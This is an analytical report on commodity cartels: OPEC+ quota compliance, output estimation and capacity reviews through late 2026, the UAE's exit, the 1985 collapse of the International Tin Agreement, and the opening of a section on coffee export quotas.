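The sum, 4.6 million, is larger than all the overproduction that OPEC+ had counted up to February 2025. After most of another year of promises, members owed more cuts than before and had put off the largest ones. The schedules recorded these obligations but did little to enforce them. Kazakhstan accounts for almost three quarters of the total, and its planned cut grows eightfold between November and June. Subtracted from its quota for early 2026, the cut promised for June would have lowered its output to about 0.9 million barrels a day, half of what it planned to pump in May 2025.

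Even so, overproduction was small compared with OPEC's earlier record. An excess of 300,000 barrels a day is about 1 per cent of the combined quotas of the eight countries making extra voluntary cuts, whereas Colgan found that OPEC's main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 per cent. Argus Media's *Opec aims to reverse output falls in 2025* (2025) calculates that OPEC+ as a whole produced 40,000 barrels a day less than its target in 2024, because other members fell short of theirs.

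### The fast return of output in 2025

Members that kept to their quotas were gaining little from it. OPEC+ was holding back 5.8 million barrels a day through three cuts. Most members had shared in a cut of 2 million since 2022, and smaller groups had added cuts of 1.65 million in April 2023 and 2.2 million in November 2023. These cuts failed to raise the price, according to CEESA's *OPEC+ Calls Time on Output Cuts* (2025), because other producers, including Iran, kept the market well supplied while China's downturn held back demand.

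Eight countries planned to restore the 2.2 million barrels a day of production over 18 months from April 2025. At the start of April they tripled the planned increase for May, to 411,000 barrels a day. They finished in September, after six months instead of 18, and also gave the UAE an extra 300,000 barrels a day, S&P Global reported.

Analysts disagreed about the purpose of the faster return. The bank UBS read it as a warning to Iraq and Kazakhstan that the others would not keep holding back while those two overproduced. CSIS's *With Extra Oil, Trump Already Has His Big Saudi Win*, by the energy analyst Clayton Seigle, found this unconvincing and argued that Saudi Arabia mainly wanted to please Trump, who was trying to get the price below $60, and to win back market share from American exporters. New onshore wells in the United States needed about $65 a barrel to break even, and Saudi Arabia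 had close to 3 million barrels a day of spare capacity.

The eight's next moves fit a bid for market share better than a punishment. They completed the return while Kazakhstan was postponing its compensation cuts, whereas countries punishing overproducers would probably have tied the pace to compliance. In October they began returning the 1.65 million as well, and when they paused for the first quarter of 2026, they cited weak seasonal demand. The increases also raised the overproducers' own quotas, so part of what had been overproduction was now allowed. The price fell only moderately. Brent stood near $63 at the end of November 2025, down 15 per cent on the year, according to Daily Sabah's *OPEC+ maintains output levels, agrees capacity mechanism* (2025).

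But the same policy could serve both purposes, as it had in 1986. Countries with spare capacity could sell more oil at the lower price. Kazakhstan was probably already producing all it could, so it earned less per barrel.

### The UAE leaves

On 28 April 2026 the UAE announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, after nearly six decades of membership. It had argued for years that its quota was too low. The baselines used to set members' quotas still dated from October 2018, with a few adjustments (The National, 2025), and the UAE had since invested heavily in new capacity. Its quota for the first quarter of 2026 was 3.41 million barrels a day. The American government put the UAE's 2025 capacity at 4.2 million, while *Opec+ agrees to keep output levels unchanged* (Rahman, 2025) gave 4.85 million and a target of 5 million by 2027. The quota therefore left between 19 and 30 per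 cent of the country's capacity idle.

Whether this was unfair depends on which estimate is right. By the American figures, Saudi Arabia could produce 11.6 million barrels a day in 2025 but produced 9.3 million, leaving 20 per cent of its capacity idle, about the same share as the UAE. By the higher estimate, the UAE's idle share was one and a half times Saudi Arabia's.

The dispute had gone on for years. In 2019 the International Energy Agency's figures showed the UAE producing well above its quota, which the UAE denied. Neil Atkinson, who worked at the agency at the time, recalls this in *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (2026), along with a clash between the UAE and Saudi Arabia that temporarily halted an OPEC+ meeting in 2021. In 2024 the group tried to satisfy the UAE by granting it an extra 300,000 barrels a day for 2025.

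The UAE cited its national interest, its investment in domestic production and the need for flexibility as world demand grew, in an official statement carried by Qazinform's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC & OPEC+* (2026). It promised to add oil gradually. The UAE had a clear financial motive, though how much it could gain is uncertain. Khaleej Times' *UAE's Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026) reports a Baker Institute estimate that freeing the spare capacity could bring in more than $50 billion a year once the expansion was complete. At the early 2026 quota, earning that much would require a price of at least $86 a barrel, even if the extra oil did not lower the price. The estimate is probably based on a lower quota or a higher price than the UAE had before the war with Iran.

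Other explanations are political. Atkinson points out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had diverged over the conflicts in Sudan and Yemen and were competing to be the region's financial centre. The UAE had also cooperated with Israel against Iran and was moving closer to the United States. Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, had complained that Gulf neighbours gave the country little political or military support against Iran. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026), saw the quarrel over capacity as a reflection of these deeper tensions.

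The timing gives the political explanations some support. OPEC+ had already agreed to assess every member's capacity and set new baselines for 2027. The UAE could expect a substantial increase, but it left before the assessment was complete. Either it expected its new baseline to be too low or it no longer wanted a quota at all.

Leaving had also become less risky. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad Energy, told Khaleej Times that with demand nearing a peak, producers of cheap oil lose money by waiting to sell it. The UAE therefore had less reason to stay for the sake of later profits. Saudi Arabia could not easily have punished the exit, because the Iran war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the sea, and oil cost more than $111 a barrel. The UAE was also better placed than its neighbours to withstand a later price war, because its government could balance its budget at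 a lower oil price.

### OPEC+ in late 2026

The war, which began in late February 2026, limited Gulf output far more than any quota did. The American government estimated that the closure of the strait would cut production by 11.3 million barrels a day in May, including 3.3 million in Saudi Arabia and 3.2 million in Iraq. At the start of November most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026).

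Meanwhile, the seven countries left from the group of eight kept raising their quotas. In September they finished reversing the cut of 1.65 million barrels a day, which left only the 2022 cut of 2 million barrels a day in place. Members that could not fill their existing quotas could easily agree to the increases.

Staying within a quota also does not show discipline when war prevents a member from exceeding it. Iraq had promised a compensation cut of 104,000 barrels a day for May 2026, and the war stopped about thirty times that amount. By simple arithmetic, Iraq could have completed its whole compensation schedule that month without restraining itself. Kazakhstan's output would be a better test, because Kazakhstan does not export through the strait and the high price gave it a stronger incentive to overproduce.

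The ministers met on 29 November 2026 but could not agree on policy for 2027. Iraq rejected the preliminary estimate of its capacity and has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise, as Mint's *OPEC+ fails to agree on 2027 oil output plan* (2026) reports. Delegates said that existing targets would stay in force for the first quarter, but the official statement gave no quotas for 2027. The ministers postponed the decision until 6 June, or earlier if market conditions allow.

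Rystad Energy expects a surplus of 5 million barrels a day in 2027 even if Gulf exports recover only partly, according to cash.ch's *Opec+ erzielt keine Einigung über Fördermengen für 2027* (2026). If that forecast is right, members will bargain over their baselines in a falling market, and the UAE will be free to produce as much as it can sell.

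## How oil producers' output is checked

Quotas and compensation cuts depend on knowing how much each member has pumped, and OPEC does not rely on the members' own figures. *OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018) explains that a member gains by overreporting when it wants a higher quota and by underreporting when it is exceeding its current one.

Iraq appears to have underreported its output when that made it look compliant and overreported it when that helped its case for a bigger quota. For 2024 it reported average output of 3.86 million barrels a day (OPEC, 2025), which was below its target of 4 million, but Argus Media estimated 4.13 million. By October 2026 OPEC+ was preparing to set new baselines, and Iraq reported 4.888 million, nearly 400,000 more than OPEC's outside sources estimated, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*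 (2026). The higher figure put Iraq further above its quota but supported its claim to a bigger one. These gaps don't prove misreporting, because the outside estimates could be wrong. But Mollet and Al Muhanna had already seen strong signs of manipulation in Iraq's data, because its oil ministry had reported almost exactly 4.36 million barrels a day every month since September 2017.

Other members report nothing, and Iran's row in the 2025 table is blank. OPEC therefore averages the estimates of outside agencies and firms, which it calls secondary sources. The six sources in 2018 were the price-reporting agencies Platts and Argus, the news publisher Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries.

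### From tankers to wells

National oil companies guard the data from their wells, so the secondary sources work backwards from what leaves the country:

output = exports by sea + domestic use + increase in stocks

Tracking tankers suits OPEC because all its members have coasts and export nearly all their oil by sea. The sources collect loading schedules, talk to port officials and follow the ships. International rules require larger ships to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, but not how much oil is on board. Tracking firms usually assume a standard cargo for each class of ship, such as 2 million barrels for a very large crude carrier. A ship's draught (how deep it sits in the water) would give a better estimate, but crews enter it by hand and often leave it unchanged after loading. Some crews switch the transponder off to evade sanctions, and tankers regularly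 load in more than one country. Even when a cargo is measured perfectly, its sailing date can distort the monthly figures. If a very large carrier sails on the first of the month instead of the day before, about 67,000 barrels a day of exports move from one month's figures to the next.

The cargo may also include condensate, a very light liquid that is usually a by-product of natural gas. OPEC does not count condensate, but many members blend it into the crude they export. Two large Nigerian fields, Agbami and Akpo, produce a liquid that could be classified as either crude or condensate. The IEA began counting it as condensate in 2016, while Energy Intelligence kept counting it as crude.

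Domestic use is harder to estimate than exports. Most of the oil used at home goes to refineries, and the sources tend to assume that these run at a steady rate unless they hear of a shutdown. Saudi Arabia also burns crude in its power stations, from 300,000 barrels a day when demand is low to 650,000 at the height of summer. It publishes the amount two months later, so until then the sources have to estimate it from past years. Iraq burns 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day and doesn't publish the figure. Its quota covers oil used at home as well as exports, but in late 2026 its oil minister argued that Iraq was complying because its exports were within the limit.

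Changes in stocks cause the most trouble when estimating production. If a country exports oil from its tanks without replacing it, an estimate that ignores the tanks will be too high. The IEA stated in its glossary in 2018 that its production estimates generally left such changes out. If a tank's roof floats on the oil, satellite firms can estimate how full the tank is by measuring the shadow that the wall casts inside. But clouds can delay the pictures, and the technique does not work for tanks with fixed roofs or for underground storage.

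### How far the estimates disagree

In 2016 the sources' monthly estimates of total OPEC output differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, or 4 to 5 per cent. That was more than the cut of 1.2 million barrels a day that OPEC agreed in November of that year. Mollet and Al Muhanna, who worked at a research centre in Riyadh, interviewed the sources and found no difference in method large enough to explain the spread.

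Averaging the sources' estimates reduces error if their errors are independent. If six sources are each typically wrong by 100,000 barrels a day, their average would then typically be wrong by about 41,000. But many of the sources consult each other before publishing, and all of them can see most of the others' past estimates. If the correlation between any two sources' errors were 0.5, the average would typically be wrong by about 76,000, and adding more sources could not bring that below about 71,000. Close agreement between the sources is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if their errors were independent.

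Mollet and Al Muhanna judged in 2018 that tanker tracking and satellite imagery were at an early stage and could not replace the traditional mix of contacts and shipping data. Both have since become more important. In February 2025 OPEC+ made Kpler, a company that tracks oil flows, one of its secondary sources. Reuters uses flow data from Kpler and the financial group LSEG in its monthly survey, as IENE's *OPEC Oil Output Falls in December on Iran and Venezuela* explains.

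The estimates are more widely used now, but they may still be inaccurate. Reuters found that estimates for Iraq and the UAE varied widely, and that many outside sources gave higher figures than the two governments did. World totals were also inconsistent. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) calculated from supply and demand that world stocks had grown by nearly 2 million barrels a day over the first three quarters of 2025, but the stocks it could observe grew by only 1.2 million a day over the first ten months. It attributed much of the difference to diverging markets for crude, gas liquids and refined products, but added that the market was becoming less transparent.

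### Who chooses the sources

OPEC's ministers choose whose estimates are used to check their own countries' output. On 31 March 2022 they voted to stop using the IEA's data. Delegates told S&P Global (2022) that the agency's work was biased against fossil fuels, and cited its plan for net-zero emissions, which called for an end to investment in new oil production. They also resented its director's appeals to pump more oil. Just before the vote, OPEC+ had approved a modest increase in output, although the IEA had lobbied for a larger one.

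OPEC may also have acted because it disliked the IEA's estimates, which had put the UAE's output well above its quota in 2019. One person familiar with the 2022 discussions complained about how far the IEA's figures differed from those of other agencies. The IEA defended its work as rigorous and objective, and made its monthly OPEC+ estimates free to the public. OPEC added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy to its list of sources.

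On 3 February 2025 a committee of OPEC+ ministers replaced Rystad and the EIA with Kpler and two other firms, OilX and ESAI. Reuters' *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (2025) quotes a statement that gave no reason beyond "thorough analysis from the OPEC Secretariat". An OPEC+ source told Reuters that the EIA had not been supplying the information the group needed and that the decision was not political. A political motive was still easy to suspect, because Trump had just returned to office and was already calling for more oil. The trade publication MEES reported that the decision was unanimous. That means Saudi Arabia, which had the most to gain from catching overproducers, also agreed, so it is less likely that overproducers had simply chosen firms that would be more lenient.

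### Iraq in November 2025

Whether a country appears to comply with its target can depend on whose figures are used. TASS's *OPEC+ surpasses November oil output plan by 23,000 bpd* (2025) reports that OPEC's figures for November 2025 put Iraq 53,000 barrels a day below its target. The IEA put Iraq 370,000 barrels a day above it. The difference of 423,000 barrels a day is about a tenth of Iraq's output.

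The IEA and OPEC both compared Iraq's output with a target that included the compensation cut Iraq had promised, so the target does not explain the difference between their findings. The IEA used a target of 4.13 million barrels a day, which is Iraq's quota of 4.26 million less the cut of 125,000. On that basis, the average estimate from OPEC's sources must have been about 4.08 million. Argus Media, one of those sources, estimated 4.09 million.

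Other estimates fell in between. Bloomberg's survey, which draws on ship tracking, put Iraq's output at 4.37 million barrels a day in December, up 80,000 from November, according to Argaam's *OPEC outputs steady in Dec 2024 despite Venezuelan supply drop* (2026). BEDigest gives OPEC's December figure, and the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) revised its own November figure down slightly.

| Iraq's output (million barrels a day) | November 2025 | December 2025 |
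|---|---|---|
| Average of OPEC's sources | 4.08 | 4.12 |
| Bloomberg survey | 4.29 | 4.37 |
| IEA | 4.47 (first estimate 4.50) | 4.34 |

Definitions probably explain less than half of the gap. The IEA's table covers crude oil, as OPEC's does, and the IEA's stricter treatment of the Nigerian fields gives no reason to think it includes condensate in Iraq's total. If the IEA counted the crude that Iraq burns for power and OPEC's sources left out all of it, this would explain 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day.

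Most of the gap looks like a disagreement about how much oil Iraq exported or used. Changes in stocks could explain some of it if the IEA still leaves them out. But to explain all of it, Iraq would have had to draw nearly 13 million barrels from storage in November, and more in October, when the IEA's figure was 520,000 barrels a day above Argus's. Iraq could not have kept that up for long. The estimates also disagree on the direction of change in December, when the IEA's fell and the other two rose.

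Iraq was making up for its earlier overproduction according to OPEC's figures, but adding 370,000 barrels a day to it according to the IEA's. That was more than the average combined excess of all the overproducers between January 2024 and February 2025. The choice of sources can therefore matter. After the changes of 2022 and 2025, there were eight. If the IEA had been a ninth, its first estimate would have raised the average by 47,000 barrels a day, putting Iraq almost exactly on target.

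The IEA also put the UAE 200,000 barrels a day above its target, whereas it was 11,000 below in OPEC's figures. The IEA put Russia 500,000 below its target, compared with 165,000 below in OPEC's figures. These differences largely cancelled out across OPEC+. The IEA estimated the group's total output at 43.25 million barrels a day, 0.4 per cent more than the 43.07 million that Argus Media reports from OPEC's sources. The group therefore had a fairly firm figure for its total output but was much less sure which members were overproducing.

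### The capacity review

Estimates of output can show whether a member exceeded its quota, but not what the quota should be. Enterprise reports that in October 2025 twelve of the eighteen members with quotas were producing less than their targets. Many of the twelve could not have reached their targets, while a few other members could pump far more than their quotas allowed. Capacity is harder to check than output because part of it is unused. Previous attempts to check it had caused trouble, and Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for.

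On 30 November 2025 OPEC+ approved a yearly review of its members' production capacity, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). OPEC+ defines capacity as the average output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, after allowing for planned maintenance. The assessments also take planned drilling and new projects into account, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the assessments would reward investment. OPEC+ planned to have the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assess 19 of its 22 members, according to MyJoyOnline. The firm had audited the Saudi state oil company's reserves before the company's 2019 share sale.

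Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under American sanctions, objected to an American auditor. Under the plan, a non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, while Iran's capacity would be its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by the secondary sources. That formula would have set Iran's baseline using output from a year of war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) reports that Iran relied on its own data instead.

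War also complicated the other assessments. The energy analyst Jorge Leon told AFP that any country producing less than it used to could plausibly call the shortfall temporary (*OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026).

The ministers approved the results as the reference for 2027 baselines on 29 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027* (2026). They postponed the decision on quotas, and some members wanted further talks with the consultants. Those talks are due to end by March 2027. The capacity figures may not be final either, because Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that each country's maximum would be approved in June. The meeting's statement included no table of national results and did not name the countries that had asked for more talks (Libnanews, 2026).

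Iraq's result became public because its government disputed it. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, close to the IEA's estimate of 4.87 million, while Iraq claims about 6 million. Under the plan Enterprise describes, each member's quota would be the same percentage of its capacity. At 90 per cent, Iraq would get 4.43 million on the consultants' figure, almost exactly its present quota, and 5.4 million on its own. The day after the meeting, an Iraqi deputy prime minister said the country was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, as Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota to 5.9 million* (2026) reports. Granting that would require the other members to give up nearly 1.5 million barrels a day between them or let the total rise.

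## The International Tin Agreement and its collapse in 1985

Governments regulated the tin market through six successive agreements from 1956 until 24 October 1985, when their fund for buying up surplus metal ran out of money. The agreements combined quotas with this fund and gave the countries that bought tin half the votes, whereas OPEC has never had more than quotas and the threat of a price war.

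Manufacturers use tin mainly to coat steel cans and to make solder. Most of it came from south-east Asia and Bolivia, while western Europe, the United States and Japan consumed about two thirds (Mallory 1990, *Conduct Unbecoming*).

### A floor, a ceiling and two blocs of votes

The members ran the agreement through the International Tin Council in London, which set a floor price and a ceiling price. According to Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a US Bureau of Mines study from shortly before the collapse, the manager of the buffer stock had to defend both prices for as long as his money and tin lasted. He could be a net buyer in the lowest third of the range and a net seller in the highest third, but he needed the Council's permission to trade in the middle third.

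Until 1982 only the producing countries had to pay for the stock, though a few consuming countries contributed voluntarily in the 1970s. The early stocks were worth 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes of tin, roughly a seventh of what the world used in a year.

If buying tin for the buffer stock was not enough to keep the price above the floor, the Council could impose export quotas, normally only once the stock held at least 5,000 tonnes. Each producer's baseline was its output or exports in the last four quarters without controls. A country that exceeded its quota could receive a smaller one for the next period or have to contribute more to the stock.

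Export quotas made it harder for the buffer stock manager to defend the price ceiling. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, points out that the quotas held up the price with less buying, so the manager had less tin to sell when the price later reached the ceiling. The agreement gave producers a reliable price floor but often failed to hold the ceiling that was meant to protect consumers.

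The producer and consumer blocs each had 1,000 votes, which the Council divided mainly according to how much tin each country produced or used. Important decisions needed two thirds of the votes in each bloc. Under the fifth agreement, Malaysia had 363 of the producers' votes and could block such a decision alone. The United States had 257 of the consumers' votes and Japan had 165, so together they could block one too.

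### Why it lasted 29 years

For most of that time the price was close to the ceiling. During the first four agreements, from 1956 to 1976, it was above the ceiling for 49 months and below the floor for one, according to Witzig. The Council's mistakes therefore cost little money. When it was slow to notice a rising price, the manager sold all his tin at a profit and the price rose above the ceiling. But if the Council was slow to notice a falling price, as Rogers explains, the manager would end up with no cash and a store of tin worth less than he had paid for it.

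The Council had also set the floor price low. The economists Smith and Schink found in a 1976 study, summarized by Witzig, that the floor averaged more than 18 per cent below the trend in the market price over 19 years.

The one serious test came in 1958, when the Soviet Union exported large amounts of tin, most of it originally Chinese. The buffer stock ran out of money and the price briefly fell below the agreement's floor. But the buffer stock had little or no debt, and it still owned its tin. The Council had already imposed export quotas, and by the end of the year it had cut them to 20,000 long tons a quarter, little more than half of what it allowed in mid-1960. Several consuming countries that were not members also helped by agreeing to restrict imports of Soviet tin, and the United States refused it on the ground that it was really Chinese. The Soviet Union then accepted a limit of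 13,500 long tons on its exports to non-communist countries.

Much of the remaining price stabilization came from an American stockpile. In 1955 the US government held 350,000 tonnes of tin for use in wartime, about two years' world consumption. It began selling the surplus in 1962, mostly when prices were high, and from 1966 it agreed to hold back sales that would conflict with the Council's purchases. Smith and Schink concluded that these sales had steadied the market far more than the buffer stock had. They thought the agreement had survived partly because it had too little power over the price to set producers and consumers against each other.

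### A rising floor and a shrinking membership

The third agreement, negotiated in 1965, added the aim of raising developing countries' export earnings and allowed the Council to borrow against the tin in its stock. Neither change mattered much while the market was strong. The Council raised the floor by 65 per cent between May 1976 and March 1980, but the market price rose faster.

Then, in the recession of 1981, consumption fell to 85 per cent of production. The Malaysian government was secretly buying tin to push up the price, as it admitted five years later, and in late 1981 the Council raised its price range again. Mallory notes that the Council regularly moved the range up but never down.

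The recession came on top of a longer decline. The world used about 175,000 tonnes of tin in 1980, almost exactly as much as in 1929. Steelmakers had learned to apply much thinner tin coatings, and can makers were switching to aluminium, which by 1980 had about 60 per cent of the American market for drinks-can bodies. UNCTAD's *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995) reports that tinplate's share of tin use in the main consuming countries fell from 40 per cent in 1963 to 32 per cent in 1983 and 23 per cent in 1992.

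The price of tin was only part of the reason can makers switched to aluminium, which is also easier to shape and recycle. But they did respond to price, and some that had gone back to tinplate switched to aluminium again when it became much cheaper after 1989. American officials had warned the Council that a high floor price would drive customers away.

The United States and Bolivia refused to join the sixth agreement, which began in 1982. The United States wanted a buffer stock of 70,000 tonnes, with compulsory contributions from producers and consumers, so that the Council would rarely need export quotas. Producers wanted 30,000 tonnes and unrestricted use of quotas. Bolivia, whose mines had the highest costs, thought the floor price was too low. Britain also had doubts but stayed in partly to improve its relations with Malaysia.

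The remaining 22 members agreed on a stock of 50,000 tonnes. Governments were to pay for 30,000 tonnes, and the Council would borrow to buy the other 20,000. The governments contributed enough for only 20,000 of their 30,000 tonnes. The agreement did not specify who would pay if the Council could not repay its debts.

### Brazil and the smugglers

In April 1982 the Council imposed strict export quotas, and members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent for three years. Outside producers and smugglers filled much of the gap. Brazil, which had the lowest costs in the world, raised its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes. Smugglers in south-east Asia sold about the same amount, and together they and Brazil supplied about a fifth of world exports.

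Brazil had stayed out of the fifth agreement because it feared that export quotas would damage its young industry, and it turned down further appeals in 1985. The smuggled tin came from the Council's own members. The Council knew about the smuggling, but its penalties applied to governments that exported above quota, and much of this tin bypassed official channels.

The members' share of world production fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 1984, so each had to make deeper cuts to reduce world supply by the same amount. More than half of this fall came from the departure of Bolivia, which had produced about 19 per cent of the members' tin. But Bolivia's output had been declining since 1977, so unlike Brazil, it was not taking customers from the remaining members.

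### How the manager held the price

With export quotas failing, the buffer stock had to support the price almost alone. It bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, more than a quarter of a year's world consumption. Once the manager had spent his cash, he turned to what Rogers calls pyramiding. Banks lent him 70 to 75 per cent of the value of the tin he held. He bought more tin with the loan and used that as security for another. If he could repeat this without limit at 75 per cent, he would end up with

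own tin × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 4 × own tin

and three quarters of it would be bought with borrowed money. A 25 per cent fall in the price would then wipe out everything the members had paid in. The agreement limited the size of the stock and interest had to be paid in cash, so he could not go that far.

He avoided the limit on the stock by using forward contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell at a later date. In a "special borrow", a metal dealer bought tin for immediate delivery and kept it off the market. The Council agreed to take the metal later and paid only interest and commission until then. Because the dealer still owned the tin, it did not count towards the official stock.

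These deals hid how much the Council would eventually have to pay. Its published figures came out quarterly and late, and covered only the tin it owned. Even member governments saw only edited reports, months late. Britain and the European Community tried to get fuller ones in 1983, but the members could not agree. The purchases also made the Council's finances look better than they were, because keeping up the market price raised the value of the tin it already held. This let it borrow more.

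Exchange rates made the position worse. The Council fixed its floor in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the dollar, but traded and borrowed mostly in pounds. As the dollar rose, so did the floor in pounds, from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. Each purchase cost more, though the tin that secured the loans also gained value in pounds. In April and May 1985 the pound recovered and the London price fell. Banks asked for more security and brokers for larger deposits, and the manager could not meet all these demands. The economists Christopher Gilbert and R. W. Anderson later suggested that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising. That would only have postponed the problem, because the fund still had no buyers for its tin at that price.

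Canada wanted to lower the floor, but Malaysia firmly opposed this and had enough votes to block it. In March 1985 the Council compromised by keeping the floor but letting the manager trade below it. In May its chairman warned members that the market could collapse and leave the Council unable to repay its debts.

The Bank of England had been worried for more than a year. In February 1984 it told the London Metal Exchange, where most of the world's trading in tin contracts took place, not to assume that governments would provide more money. It did not warn the banks lending to the Council, because it considered such risks their own business. A few brokers stopped dealing with the Council, but most continued.

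### The crash

In September 1985 the producing countries agreed to plan a contribution of £60 million. One country offered to pay its share early but never did, and the banks froze the Council's credit. On the morning of 24 October the manager telephoned the exchange to say he had no money left to support the price. The exchange suspended trading in tin and did not resume it until June 1989.

The Council owed £897 million gross, about a third of it to 16 banks and other financial institutions and the rest to brokers. Prest (1986), in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, also puts the default at almost £900 million. Rogers gives a lower figure of more than £300 million, which is close to what the Council owed the banks alone.

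Auditors found that about 120,800 tonnes of tin, eight months' world consumption, would probably have to be sold. At the last price before the suspension, £8,330 a tonne, it would have been worth about £1 billion, more than the gross debts. At £6,250, the price at which the exchange settled outstanding contracts in March 1986, it was worth £755 million. Soon afterwards tin fell below £4,000, which reduced the value of the 120,800 tonnes to less than £485 million. The comparison is rough, but it explains how the Council could look solvent as long as it kept buying.

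Creditors proposed a new company to take over the tin and sell it gradually over three years. Governments would put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. Most members gave conditional support, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected the plan on 6 March 1986. Indonesia objected to its £15 million share. By one estimate, the Council's price support had transferred £500 million to producers in 1984 alone. But the rescue would mainly have helped creditors and would not have restored that support, so producers had little reason to pay for it.

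At prices below £4,000 a tonne, the average cost of mining tin exceeded its selling price in every producing country except Brazil. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its mines, cutting 5,000 jobs, and Thailand closed 40 per cent, cutting 8,500. Bolivia's mines laid off more than 20,000 people, although Mallory attributes much of this to high costs and mismanagement that predated the crash. One London broker went bankrupt and six others stopped trading on the exchange floor.

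### Who owed the Council's debts

The creditors first pursued the Council, which claimed immunity from British courts. Standard Chartered Bank overcame this claim because the Council had waived its immunity in the loan document, and a few brokers won awards in arbitration. Three creditors reached settlements in April 1986, after which the Council had no unpledged tin left to offer. The High Court also refused to wind up the Council as it would an insolvent company.

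The remaining creditors sued the member states on three alternative grounds: that the Council had no legal existence apart from its members, that the members shared its debts as business partners would, and that it had acted as their agent. In 1988 the Court of Appeal rejected all three by two to one. The majority held that the treaty had created a separate legal body, which had signed the contracts in its own name, and found nothing in the text to suggest that the members had meant to guarantee its debts. Lord Justice Nourse dissented, arguing that under international law a separate legal identity did not release the members from liability. The court nevertheless said the members had a moral duty to see the creditors paid.

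The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1989. That December, the creditors who had sued the governments settled for £182.5 million, without any admission of liability. Mallory puts this at about 40 per cent of their claims. Britain and Japan had closed the last gap by offering more than their share.

Banks had assumed that rich governments would back the Council's debts. Mallory doubts that the banks fully believed this, because they had demanded tin worth 125 per cent of their loans as security. Members of the international rubber agreement later limited their liability to what they had contributed.

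### The producers try alone

Seven producing countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Bolivia, formed the Association of Tin Producing Countries in 1983. The association had no buffer stock, and consumers had no vote in it. In March 1987 its members introduced quotas meant to reduce their exports by 8 per cent. Brazil and China did not join but agreed to limit their own exports.

At first the plan appeared to work. Between 1986 and 1988 the world used about 45,000 tonnes more primary tin than it produced, and by mid-1989 most of the surplus stock had gone. In April 1989 the price had recovered to 93 per cent of its pre-crash level. The quotas were not the only reason, since mine closures had cut world output by 8 per cent before the quotas began, and a stronger world economy increased demand.

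Producers soon responded to the higher price by supplying more tin. World production was 11 per cent higher in 1988 than in 1986, and in August 1989 Malaysia accused Brazil and China of greatly exceeding their limits. Smugglers were also taking tin out of Brazil. Stocks rose from 33,200 to 43,200 tonnes during the quota period that ended in February 1990, and by then the price had fallen back to its late-1987 level. Demand then dropped with the recession of the early 1990s and the economic collapse in the former Soviet Union. In October 1993 tin sold for $4,375 a tonne, down from about $6,200 in early 1990. China did not join the association until April 1994.

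### The wrong price, too small a share or bad management?

Bad management explains the size of the debts better than the failure itself. The manager had to defend a price floor that only the Council could lower. Rogers suggests that a less able manager would have run out of money sooner and left much smaller debts. Member governments had also made supervision difficult by accepting late and incomplete reports.

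Prest concludes that a commodity agreement needs both a realistic price and control over a high proportion of production. In tin the two were closely connected, because the high floor gave Brazil a better return on new mines, and every tonne Brazil added made the floor harder to defend. But a lower floor would probably not have stopped Brazil, which kept up its output in 1986, when tin cost less than £4,000 a tonne, and produced 44,000 tonnes in 1988. The Council would have struggled to find any floor that kept most Malaysian and Bolivian mines open without also leaving Brazil a comfortable profit.

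A larger share would have helped, but the later quotas suggest it would not have been enough. Brazil and China both cooperated with the association, and the surplus still returned within about two years, once the price had recovered.

The floor was therefore the more basic mistake, and the voting rules made it hard to correct. Mallory traces the mistake to the members' disagreement over whether they were steadying the price or raising it, and he considers that disagreement the main cause of the collapse. If the members had lowered the floor in 1982, some of the same mines would still have closed, but the Council would have had far less tin to sell and far less money to repay.

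## Coffee export quotas, 1962 to 1989

Coffee-importing countries had half the votes in the coffee agreement, as tin-consuming countries did in the tin agreement. The tin agreement relied on producers to keep to their export quotas, but customs officers in coffee-importing countries turned away coffee shipped above quota, even though the quotas raised the price their own citizens paid. They did this until July 1989, except when the members suspended the quotas for much of the 1970s and from February 1986 to October 1987.

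In the early twentieth century Brazil supplied more than 60 per cent of the market and tried to support the price on its own by holding back part of its crop. *The Failure of International Commodity Agreements* (Quill, 1994) explains that high prices in the 1920s encouraged so much planting that Brazil ended up burning coffee and losing market share. Brazil and Colombia negotiated over a joint scheme for much of the 1930s. *The Political Economy of Commodity Cartel Formation* (Robles-Baez, Medina and Bucheli, 2025) found that a cartel formed only when several conditions were met, including the presence of a third party strong enough to enforce it. The United States took on that role in 1940, when it signed an agreement with fourteen Latin American countries that divided the US market among them.

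### Quotas and certificates

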